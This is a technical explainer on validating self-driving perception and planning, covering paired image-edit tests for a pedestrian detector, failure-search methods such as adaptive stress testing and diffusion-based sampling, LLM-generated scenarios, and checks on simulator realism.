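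These results may not carry over to pedestrians. For the appearance edits, the researchers used only images whose largest object filled more than 20% of the picture, and they removed people and animals facing the camera because the generator distorted their faces. A pedestrian 40 m away fills much less of the picture, and many pedestrians face the car's camera. The generated night scenes also resembled real images less closely than an older method's did, which is a concern for any test at dusk.

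### A paired test for the bicycle

To test the bicycle hypothesis, an engineer can take 100 dusk pictures of different pedestrians and have an editor place a bicycle between each person and the camera. This edit is difficult. In *TrafficImag* (2026), which covers roadside traffic scenes, the image editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of attempts to remove a vehicle but only 76.7% of attempts to insert one, because an inserted vehicle needs the right position, size, lighting and contact with the ground. Removing bicycles from pictures that already contain them is also difficult, since the editor would have to invent the legs behind the frame.

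The engineer also reconstructs the same part of each picture without adding a bicycle. Both pictures in a pair then pass through the generator, so its general effects on them should be similar. Reviewers replace failed edits before anyone runs the detector, because seeing its results might lead them to keep the pictures that support the hypothesis.

Suppose that the results are:

| | Found without the bicycle | Missed without the bicycle |
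|---|---|---|
| Found with the bicycle | 81 | 2 |
| Missed with the bicycle | 14 | 3 |

The miss rate is 17% with the bicycle and 5% without it. The 84 pairs with the same result in both pictures don't show which way the bicycle pushes the detector, so the test uses only the other 16. If the bicycle made no difference, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, is

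*p* = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.004

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two heads in 16 tosses. This exact sign test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is less certain. The miss rate rose by 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4 to 20 points. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, so a hundred frames of the same five people would give a far less reliable result.

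The engineer can then test whether the covered legs or the bicycle itself causes the misses by making two more sets of 100 pairs. Suppose adding a low wall in front of the legs produces 12 new misses and removes three (*p* ≈ 0.04), while adding a bicycle behind the person, which leaves the legs visible, produces four and removes three. This pattern would suggest that the covered legs are the cause.

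### Four ways an edited image can mislead

**The edit changes something else.** When Yin and colleagues' program changed an object's material to wood, it sometimes also turned the object brown. An editor that adds a bicycle might also darken the person's coat. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check that marks the area where the change belongs, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside. This would catch a lamp post that disappeared outside the marked area but not a coat that darkened inside it, so people still have to inspect the images. For *SparseWAM* (2026), which used 400 driving images for each of four kinds of edit, two annotators inspected every result. They checked that the edit was complete, that the road, the other road users and the viewpoint were unchanged, and that the picture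 looked real.

**The generator leaves artefacts.** *RealWeather* (2026), which presents a program that changes the weather in driving scenes, reports that glare in a real image could cause unnatural rain or snow in the edited one unless the program was adapted to real images. A detector might react to these artefacts instead of the weather. The main check is to run the detector on images that the generator has reconstructed without the edit. If the detector misses many objects that it found in the originals, the generator is unsuitable for the test. A good image-quality score is no substitute for this check. *FogDrive* reports that two standard quality measures failed to predict how well detectors performed.

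**The label becomes false.** An editor may move the person, so that the old box no longer fits, or paint over them. Annotators who haven't seen the original labels can draw new boxes on a sample of the edited images, and the engineer can count how many differ from the originals. If fog is so heavy that no annotator can see the pedestrian, a miss is weak evidence of a fault in the model, but deleting the label would hide a real danger, because the person would still be on the road. The engineer should record these cases separately as a limit of the camera. The remedy may be another sensor, a lower speed or a narrower operational design domain.

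**The generator may have the same weaknesses as the detector.** Both models learn from photographs, and both training sets may include few people pushing bicycles at night. The generator may then draw only easy, typical examples, like the men in ties in Li and colleagues' study, and the detector would pass despite its weakness. Automatic filters can make this worse. Yin and colleagues used another segmentation model to find badly generated areas and exclude them from the scores, but a model with the same weakness as those under test could also exclude genuine failures. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026), a general-purpose image model rated pictures in different weather as too similar because they contained the same objects, so the researchers had to use a model trained to recognise weather.

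Images from a different source help reveal a shared blind spot. A simulator can render pairs that are identical except for one feature, as Theodoridis and colleagues did, although everything in them looks simulated. The strongest check is a small set of real pictures. A manufacturer could film 30 volunteers crossing a test track at dusk, each once with a bicycle and once without. If the detector missed five volunteers only when they had the bicycle, and none only when they didn't, the sign test would give *p* ≈ 0.06. This would be weak evidence by itself, but it would agree with the result from the edited images.

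Filming also records the whole crossing. *AutoMT* (2025) describes generating such sequences by having a video model continue from one edited image, but the generated movement may be wrong as well. In real footage, the engineer can count how many frames in a row the detector misses and compare that number with the limit from the braking calculation.

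## Searching for dangerous driving scenarios in simulation

In a track test, volunteers cross the road in front of a car at one place, in one evening's light, with the car driven at a few speeds. A simulator can run thousands of crossings with other speeds, lighting and timing. There are too many combinations to run them all, so a program has to choose which ones to simulate.

### The four parts of a search

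- **A simulator** moves the car and the other road users in small time steps. It gives the driving software either rendered sensor data, which tests the detector, or the positions of objects, which tests only the software behind it. Engineers can inject errors into these positions.
- **A parameter space** contains everything the program may vary. Some parameters hold for the whole run, such as a pedestrian's walking speed. Disturbances, such as the error in a perceived position, can change at every step.
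- **A failure test** decides which runs count as failures. A margin works better than a plain pass or fail, because the program can tell when it is getting closer. For the car in the running example, at 50 km/h on a dry road, the margin can be the distance at which it decides to brake, minus the 16.7 m it needs to stop.
- **A probability model** gives the likelihood of each disturbance in real use. Without one, a program can find failures but can't tell which are likely.

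### Why random sampling wastes effort

The simplest search draws disturbances from the probability model and counts the failures. If a run fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a system that fails once in 100,000 runs, 2,000 runs have a 2% chance of showing a failure.

Estimating how often a self-driving car crashes can take millions of simulation runs. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated an automated car on 400 m stretches of highway and measured 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per stretch. Estimating that rate to within 30% by random sampling took 190 million runs, only about 30 of which ended in a crash. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe how this problem gets worse as a system becomes safer and produces fewer failures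 to learn from.

The alternatives differ in what they optimise:

| Method | What it optimises | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter optimisation | The smallest safety margin | A few parameters describe the scenario, and the question is whether it can fail at all |
| Adaptive stress testing | A failure first, then its likelihood | Disturbances change at every step, and one likely example is enough |
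| Diffusion-based failure sampling | A match to the whole range of likely failures | Engineers need different kinds of failure and can afford more runs per failure |
| Importance sampling | The precision of an estimated failure rate | Engineers need a rate and trust the probability model |
| Language models | A match to a situation described in words | Nobody has yet defined parameters for the situation |

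### Optimising the parameters of a scenario

A genetic algorithm starts with a group of scenarios, changes them at random, runs them, keeps those with the worst results and repeats. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *SafePlanner* to test the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. They read Apollo's code to find the 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to turning at a traffic light. They then combined the transitions they could simulate with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. A run failed if the car hit something, got stuck or did not complete its trip.

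The program ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours. Kim and colleagues reduced these to 156 distinct cases, which they manually traced to 15 root causes. When they patched four of the causes, those problems disappeared. The number of root causes is more useful to a developer than the number of hazardous behaviours, because one fault can cause hundreds of collisions.

An optimiser that only minimises the margin tends to find the most extreme failure, however unlikely. For the pedestrian detector, it might combine the darkest night, the fastest walker and the worst moment to step out.

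### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a tester can force a collision in almost any system, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. This is the sequence with the highest value of

*p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ)

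The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step the agent chooses a disturbance *x* and receives

- log *p*(*x*) while the run continues,
- a fixed bonus, which may be zero, if the run ends in a failure,
- minus the miss distance if the run ends safely.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so an agent that maximises its total reward also maximises the likelihood. The penalty for a safe run has to be large enough that even an unlikely failure earns a higher total reward.

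The result depends heavily on the probability model. For example, the car at 50 km/h has ten frames in which to detect a pedestrian three times in a row. If every frame has an independent 4% chance of a miss, the most likely failures contain only three misses, such as in frames 3, 6 and 9. That sequence has a log-probability of 3 × ln 0.04 + 7 × ln 0.96 = −9.9, which is a probability of about 5 in 100,000. Eight misses followed by two detections are far less likely, with a log-probability of −25.8. But if the detector misses the same person again 90% of the time after one miss, the most likely failure is to miss the person in all ten frames, with a probability of 0.04 × 0.9⁹ = 1.5%. Switching to this second model would lead an engineer to look for people the detector misses entirely instead of flickering detections.

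AST comes from aviation, where Lee and colleagues used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They had only the compiled program and could not see its internal state, so the agent chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator and could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in one but not the other. This would show whether a repair to the detector had caused new failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended AST to road vehicles and used deep reinforcement learning to find failures that were more probable than those found by the earlier tree search.

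### Diffusion-based failure sampling

AST tends to settle on one kind of failure. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, wanted a sample of all the likely kinds. Their method, DiFS, trains a diffusion model to generate sequences of disturbances instead of images:

1. Draw sequences from the probability model, run them and record the margin of each.
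2. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences that lead to a requested margin.
3. Request margins between the current threshold and failure, run the generated sequences and record the margins they actually reach.
4. Lower the threshold to the level that the worst 30% or 50% of the new runs reach, and retrain on the most dangerous sequences so far.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

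To check whether DiFS left out any kinds of failure, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 failures per problem by random sampling. For a simulated lunar lander this took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. They then measured coverage, the share of these failures that had a generated failure close by:

| Problem | Method | Runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
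| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | AST | 41% | 0.2% |

On the lander, AST produced failures more often but found almost none of the variety of possible failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model that can start from any arrangement of traffic at a four-way intersection.

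### A test on a commercial truck planner

Earlier tests of AST and DiFS on road vehicles used simple driver models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests both on the planner of a commercial automated truck. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, helped fund the work and employs three of the nine authors.

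In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. At every step, a program shifts the position at which the truck perceives the car. The shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviations that grow with distance:

- along the road: 0.02 × distance + 1
- across the road: 0.00625 × distance + 0.2

If the distances are in metres, the typical errors in the measured position of a car 50 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side are 2 m along the road and 0.22 m across it.

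The AST agent received log *p* of the shift at each step and nothing extra for a collision. If the run ended safely, it lost

α + *c* × smallest distance to the car

with α = 5,000 and *c* = 1,000 in the main experiments. AST and DiFS each trained on 1,000 runs before the evaluation:

| | Random sampling | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0 | 94.6% | 3.1% |
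| Evaluation time | 26.2 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Average log-probability | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared impact speed | – | 165 | 115 |

The costs cover only the rented computer during evaluation. Training took another 8.9 hours for AST and 13 hours for DiFS, but even with training, both methods used less time than the random runs that found nothing. (The percentages are slightly off: DiFS produced nine collisions, which is 3.0% of 300.)

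Under the same kind of random testing, the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers follow traffic, crashed in 40.1% of runs, so finding failures in that model would have been easy. Warner and colleagues take the commercial planner's 2,000 runs without a crash as a sign of high reliability, but that result rules out only crash rates above about 0.15% per cut-in, at 95% confidence.

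#### Likelihood and variety

AST found collisions with about a twentieth of the computation, but they were much less likely ones. The average log-probabilities differed by 1,380, which, taken literally, would make a typical AST sequence 10⁵⁹⁹ times less probable than a typical DiFS sequence. The exact factor means little because each total covers only the time up to the collision, so shorter runs add up fewer terms. Still, the noise in the DiFS collisions was about as likely as the noise in the random runs.

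AST's collision share also depended on its settings. In preliminary tests, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the share from 96% to 3%. Reducing α from 10,000 to 500 cut it to 45%, but the noise became more likely, because the agent had less to gain from forcing a collision.

The AST collisions all followed a similar pattern. When the researchers moved the cut-in 5 m closer or further away, the trained agent caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one exact position, but 300 such collisions may count as only one finding.

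#### Grouping the failures

Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis on 300 AST collisions to describe what the failures had in common. This method finds a few patterns that, combined in different amounts, reproduce as much of the variation in the data as possible. The researchers sorted the patterns into three groups and rebuilt a typical noise sequence for each. Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried, so an engineer could keep them as compact tests for the next version of the planner.

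Warner and colleagues' conclusion that errors along the road matter more is less convincing. Those errors varied widely across the collisions, and the first three components explained only 40% of the variation. The sideways errors were similar in all the collisions, so they may be the ones a collision requires. The researchers themselves report that a collision required a shift to the left. Replaying each kind of error alone would show which matters more.

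The analysis also covers only the collisions AST found, so it may reflect the agent's behavior as much as the truck's weaknesses. For example, the agent shifted the car to the right before many collisions, for no useful purpose.

#### Unavoidable collisions and planner failures

Warner and colleagues divided the nine DiFS collisions by how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid them. Four would have required more than 7 m/s², the most the truck can manage, so they call these unavoidable and count the other five as planner failures. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

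The word "unavoidable" may be too strong. The longer a vehicle waits to brake, the harder it must brake, and on average the required braking passed 7 m/s² only 0.23 seconds before impact. Earlier braking could have prevented the collision if the car was already in the lane before then, but the label is fair if the car had only just entered it. "Planner failure" may also be misleading, because the planner was acting on a false position and the perception system may be what needs fixing.

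#### The assumed noise

Warner and colleagues treat the noise model as an upper limit on sensor error, rather than basing it on measurements of the truck's sensors. They argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. This argument covers the size of the errors but not their persistence. The model adds up the log-probability of each step as if the errors were independent, but a badly aligned sensor could shift a car's apparent position by 30 cm in the same direction for the whole manoeuvre. The model would assign that sequence an extremely low probability, although it would happen every time in a truck with that sensor.

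### From a failure share to a failure rate

The truck did not crash in 94.6% of cut-ins, or in 3.1%. These figures show how often each search produced a collision after learning to produce them. Importance sampling can turn such results into an estimate of the real rate by giving less weight to situations that the search made too common. If *q*(*x*) is the probability with which the search generates a run *x*, and *p*(*x*) is its probability in real use, then

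estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × sum of *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) over all runs that failed

where *n* is the total number of runs. The search must have some chance of generating every possible failure, or the estimate will leave some out.

Suppose that one in 10,000 crossings in traffic involves a person pushing a bicycle at dusk. An engineer simulates 1,000 crossings, half of them of this kind, and the car hits the person in 50 of them. The collision rate in simulation is 5%. To estimate the rate in traffic, the engineer weights each collision by the frequency of such crossings in traffic divided by their frequency in simulation, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate is then 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one collision in 100,000 crossings.

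A single additional collision could change the estimate greatly. If the car also hit one ordinary pedestrian in the other 500 runs, that collision would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate 200-fold, to one in 500. Liu and Feng warn that in complex scenes the estimates can vary so much that importance sampling becomes very inefficient.

Feng and colleagues made the method work for longer drives by training the vehicles around the test car to make dangerous moves at chosen moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because almost every step of a drive is uneventful. In a related experiment on finding crashes, their "dense" version discarded 99.3% of the steps and learned only from the critical ones. Among the trained vehicles, the test car crashed in 0.321% of runs, about 20,000 times the rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with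 the natural rate, and the estimate required an average of 91,000 runs instead of 190 million. The researchers also drove a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles.

Warner and colleagues give no weighted estimate, despite the title of their paper. Even a perfect estimate would be a failure rate per cut-in under the assumed noise. To compare it with a limit per kilometre, a manufacturer would also need to know how often trucks encounter such cut-ins and how often they fail in other situations.

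### Scenarios written by language models

A genetic algorithm can vary only what an engineer has defined, but a language model can write a new type of scenario from a sentence or a crash report. Producing enough scenarios is no longer a problem, as *AgentDrive* (2026) contains 300,000 generated with a language model, which differ in seven respects, including road layout, driver behaviour and traffic density. Ensuring their quality is harder, and the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists poor variety, realism and consistency among the weaknesses of generated tests. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), which starts from crash data, reports that earlier generators could produce scripts with syntax errors or self-contradictory scenes.

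Researchers also disagree about what makes a scenario valid. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) counted a script as successful if it ran and produced the requested type of collision. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim checked the format before each run and estimated afterwards whether the collision was avoidable. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues required the danger to occur and the vehicle under test to be able to escape it.

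| | Valid scenarios | Variety | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* | High success rates | Three types of collision | The prompt asks for the collision |
| Ghazal and colleagues | 8,991 of up to 9,000 had the right format | Two cars around a third, on one map | A collision in 91% of runs |
| Zeng and colleagues | 152 of 698 attempts | 11 of 16 types of crash | Two planners failed in 6% to 18% of valid scenarios |

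#### Feedback from the simulator

Ghazal and colleagues gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, a grid of eight positions around the test car. The model chose positions and speeds for two other cars at each of six time steps. When the collision rate or the time to collision stopped improving, a larger model, GPT-5 mini, analyzed the latest results and generated advice.

The simulated car crashed in 91% of runs, compared with 79% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid, and 64% for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback. PAFOT still produced more collisions per simulated hour (179 compared with 136), though its results varied more between runs. The main driving system tested was the simulator's built-in autopilot, so these figures are weak evidence of how a commercial system would perform.

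The measure of variety hardly distinguishes between kinds of failure, because it counts two collisions as different if any car was in a different grid position or 10 mph speed band at any step. By this measure, each search found about 404 kinds of failure among 408 collisions. By contrast, Kim and colleagues manually traced 520 hazardous behaviours to 15 causes.

It is also unclear whether the larger model helped. In the faster of two settings, scenarios written with its advice made up 78% of all scenarios and produced 77% of the collisions. They led to a collision slightly less often than those written without advice (90.8% compared with 92.6%). The larger model gave advice only when the search was going badly, so the lower rate doesn't prove that its advice was useless. Ghazal and colleagues did not test how the search would have continued without it.

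#### Building in a way out

Zeng and colleagues use the language model only to write the requirements for a scenario:

1. The model turns a description, such as a car turning across another's path, into logical conditions with time limits. Each condition names the vehicle that the program may move to satisfy it.
2. A checker returns any errors to the model for repair.
3. A solver takes existing traffic and changes the attacking vehicle's path as little as possible, until it endangers a test vehicle that does not react.
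4. The solver fixes that path and works out a safe response for the test vehicle, which may begin only once the attack is observable.
5. Separate programs judge whether the danger occurred and whether the response avoided it.

The method depends on assigning each condition to one vehicle. It produced valid scenarios in 71% of 400 attempts for two common situations, a car cutting in and a car ahead braking, compared with 57% for a hand-tuned objective. When the conditions for the test vehicle's safety could also move the attacker, the rate fell to 1% because the solver moved the attacker out of the way.

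New descriptions were harder, and six recent language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced 152 valid scenarios in 698 attempts (22%). When the models wrote program code for the objective instead, 100 attempts succeeded. The comparison the researchers planned in advance showed a smaller difference, which could be due to chance. Many drafts failed because they required a turning or crossing attacker to stay in the test vehicle's lane from the start. The 11 crash types with at least one valid scenario account for 46.9% of crashes in a US classification.

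Two learned planners failed in 6% to 18% of 200 valid scenarios, compared with 0% to 4% of the original traffic from which the solver made them. As in the truck study, these failure rates depend on the scenarios as well as the planner. When Zeng and colleagues required the car ahead to brake harder, one planner's failure rate on the same 64 cases rose from 13% to 42%.

These scenarios test planning, since they contain paths but no sensor data. To test the pedestrian detector, an engineer would have to render the scenes and add lighting, clothing and the bicycle.

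### Implausible scenarios and collisions nobody could avoid

Unless its options are restricted, a search will generate scenarios in which people and vehicles behave absurdly. Limits on speed and acceleration remove the impossible cases. Zeng and colleagues, for example, keep pedestrians below 3.5 m/s. They also compare the generated vehicles' acceleration with that of recorded traffic, and find that the attacking vehicles differ from it more than the vehicles did before editing. Some difference is unavoidable because attacks are unusual, so people still have to judge whether a road user might behave that way.

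Whether a collision counts as avoidable can depend heavily on the rule used. Ghazal and colleagues call it avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 m of free space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. When they lowered the car's speed from 97 to 77 km/h, the avoidable share rose from 40% to 80% for their own method and from 24% to 79% for ChatScene, but stayed at 31% for PAFOT. The rule also excludes anything the car could have done before those two seconds. It is better to assess avoidability from the moment the danger becomes visible. Zeng and colleagues did this for 284 valid scenarios, and in every one the test vehicle could have avoided a collision by braking in its lane at no more than 2 m/s².

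To check whether perception errors caused a collision, the engineer can run it again and give the driving software the true positions from the simulator. If the car now stops, the detector's errors were the cause, but if it still hits the person, better detection would not have helped. For example, if someone steps out from behind a van 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car can't stop in that distance even with a perfect detector. The engineer should still keep the case, because the car could avoid the collision by driving more slowly past parked vehicles. At 30 km/h it needs only about 7 m to stop.

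## Checking whether a simulator can be believed

When a simulated car hits a person pushing a bicycle, the cause may be the car's software or the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. The simulator can produce false alarms, which are failures that don't happen in reality, and these waste engineers' time. It can also create false confidence by missing failures that do happen in reality, which then reach the road.

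### Object lists and sensor data

If a simulator sends the planner only a list of objects, the detector never runs. Engineers can inject errors into the list, but they have to choose which ones, so this kind of simulator could not have revealed that a detector misses people who wear reflective strips.

A sensor simulator computes the camera image or lidar points in which the detector has to find the pedestrian. This can reveal a perception failure directly, provided the simulated data contain whatever triggers the failure. If a detector misses pedestrians wearing reflective strips, for example, it may still pass the test when the simulated strips don't shine in the headlights as real ones do.

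Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception.

### Three ways to produce sensor data

| Method | Starting material | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine | 3D models of streets, vehicles and people | Artificial-looking surfaces, reflections and road users |
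| Reconstruction | Recordings of a real drive | Damaged images away from the recorded route |
| Learned world model | Large collections of video | Objects that vanish or slide, blur that grows with time, wrong responses to the car's driving |

#### Game engines

A game engine places 3D models in a scene and calculates how light from them reaches the camera. The program stores the position of every pedestrian, so the labels are exact, and engineers can repeat a pedestrian's crossing with only the lighting changed. CARLA, an open-source simulator of this type, appears in 45 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, more than any other.

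CARLA's images differ enough from real ones to affect detectors. *NeuralSRender* (2026) trained a detector on CARLA videos and tested it on real photographs, where its average precision was 16.7 out of 100. Training on the same videos after a diffusion model had made them look more realistic raised the score to 19.4. A safety test does the reverse, running a detector trained on real images on simulated ones, so these figures don't show how many false alarms CARLA would cause.

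#### Reconstruction from recorded drives

In a neural radiance field, a neural network gives the colour and opacity of every point in a recorded scene. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs instead, which are faster to draw. Both methods follow a line from the camera through each pixel and add up what it meets:

pixel colour = *c*₁α₁ + *c*₂α₂(1 − α₁) + *c*₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

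Here *c* is the colour and α the opacity of each point or blob, numbered from the camera outwards. A program adjusts these values until the computed images match the recorded ones. The recording contains little information about surfaces that were never in the camera's view, so the images become unreliable when the simulated car moves far from the original route. Emergency braking suits this method because the car stays in its lane and mainly changes its speed. Walking people are harder to simulate because their bodies change shape. *In the Driver's Seat* reports that engineers named deformation, materials and reflections as remaining difficulties.

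Lidar has its own errors because some beams never return to the sensor. *SaLF* (2025), which presents a reconstruction simulator for cameras and lidar, reports that two earlier simulators correctly predicted 96.2% and 91.0% of the time whether a beam would return.

Developers report small gaps between real sensor data and their own reconstructions, but the size of the gap depends on what they compare. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that planning scores on real and reconstructed data differ by only about 1%. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also concludes that its reconstructed images are good enough for evaluating planning. Yet a perception score, the overlap between predicted and correct maps of the surroundings, fell from 46.0 on real images to 37.6 on reconstructed ones. The reconstructed images showed other viewpoints, which may explain part of the drop. A planner can often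 choose the same path despite worse perception, so agreement between plans is weak evidence that a detector performs equally well on real and reconstructed data. Averages can also match by accident, for example if the car fails in five scenes in reality and in five different ones in simulation.

#### Learned world models

A learned world model generates the next sensor images from the previous ones and from the car's steering and speed. It can continue a scene that nobody recorded or modelled.

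Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, presented a world model in February that generates both camera images and lidar data. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose model by Google DeepMind. Engineers can change a scene by giving written instructions, altering the layout of the road and its users, or changing how the car drives. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant. Waymo says that the images stay realistic on new routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down, but that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations. The announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out.

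Outsiders can measure only the models they can run. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark of such models, found that all those it tested fell well short of real data. *Orbis* (2025), which presents a competing model, reports that images from earlier models blur during turns. One of them, Vista, could not recover from its own blurred images and stopped the car within ten seconds. The earlier models also made the car slide sideways or jitter. For *BirdDreams* (2026), people compared generated videos and could flag vehicles that teleported, passed through objects, or suddenly appeared or disappeared.

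Such faults can look like detector errors. If a generated pedestrian vanishes for four frames, a perfect detector reports nobody in those frames, and a test program may count four misses. In a game engine, the program can look up where the person was. A world model may keep no such record, so someone has to label the generated images before counting misses.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, tested whether Vista and a newer model, Epona, follow driving commands. They gave each model 400 commanded paths covering eight kinds of manoeuvre and used another program to work out how the car had moved in the generated video:

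| | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video in a standard quality measure (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Commanded manoeuvre carried out | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista made better-looking video, but Epona followed driving commands better. Both models matched the commands more often than the 12.5% expected from random choice, so both responded to them.

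The test in which a pedestrian appears 30 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h lasts about 3.1 seconds: 0.96 seconds until the last moment to decide, 0.3 seconds of delay and 1.8 seconds of braking. Vista's limit is too short for this test, and Epona's barely covers it. An error of 1.8 m is also large when the car needs 16.7 m to stop. Worse, both models were poor at following commands to start or stop, and an emergency braking test depends on stopping. Newer models may do better, but Waymo's announcement gives no comparable figures.

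### An early comparison with a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated failures with a real car. They built a digital copy of a Californian test site in a game-engine simulator and had Baidu's Apollo software turn right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. A program varied the pedestrian's starting time, walking distance and pause. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases counted as unsafe because the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian.

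The researchers chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

One of the five was a collision, which happened after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The other unsafe runs resulted from problems in prediction or planning, so the study provides only one confirmed perception failure.

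The numbers are small, so even if all runs were independent, five out of eight would be compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 91%. In the one case that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track, the smallest distance was 5.85 m in simulation and 1.94 m on the track. Such differences came partly from the test equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was useful for picking cases to run on the track but not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. The track work took about eight people a full day, half of it spent on setup.

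### A validation procedure

#### Replay matched scenes

To validate a simulator for the bicycle test, engineers can drive the car towards a dummy at dusk, with and without a bicycle, and record every crossing. They then recreate each crossing in the simulator. The simulated dummy has to start moving when the real one did, rather than at the planned time. Fremont and colleagues did this for several track runs and simulated each one five times. The repeats differed less from one another than from the real run, so chance variation in the software did not explain the whole gap between simulation and track.

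The crossings selected for track tests should include some that the car passes in simulation. If engineers test only the simulated failures, they can find false alarms but not crossings where the car passes in simulation and fails on the track.

#### Compare detections as well as appearance

A detector may respond to details that people don't notice, so it isn't enough for a simulated image to look like the real one. *SaLF* therefore ran the same driving software on real and simulated versions of 187 highway recordings. It compared the boxes from the simulated images with the boxes from the real ones, instead of with the correct labels, because a good simulator should also reproduce the detector's mistakes.

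For emergency braking, a difference of one frame can change the outcome. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in frames 8, 9 and 10 in simulation, and the car stops in time. If it finds the real pedestrian in frames 9, 10 and 11, the decision to brake comes a tenth of a second later, when the car is 16.1 m away. The car needs 16.7 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at roughly 10 km/h.

A perception model may make the same detection in a real image and a simulated one for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) paired 96 real street images with synthetic versions from each of ten image generators. It tested three perception models, one that predicts steering and two that mark the drivable road and the lane lines. To find which parts of an image a model relied on, a program changed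 the image as little as possible until the model's output shifted by a set amount. The changed pixels show where the model is sensitive.

Whether two images looked alike or produced similar outputs did not reliably indicate whether a model relied on the same parts of both. When the researchers repeated the test on 60 pairs from two other scenes, the rank correlation between agreement in output and the difference in the parts used was close to zero for all three models (−0.07 to −0.02).

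Output agreement alone can favour a broken simulator. Safaei and colleagues classify one generator as failed, and its images differed most from their targets. It still had the best agreement on drivable road, with an overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary generator.

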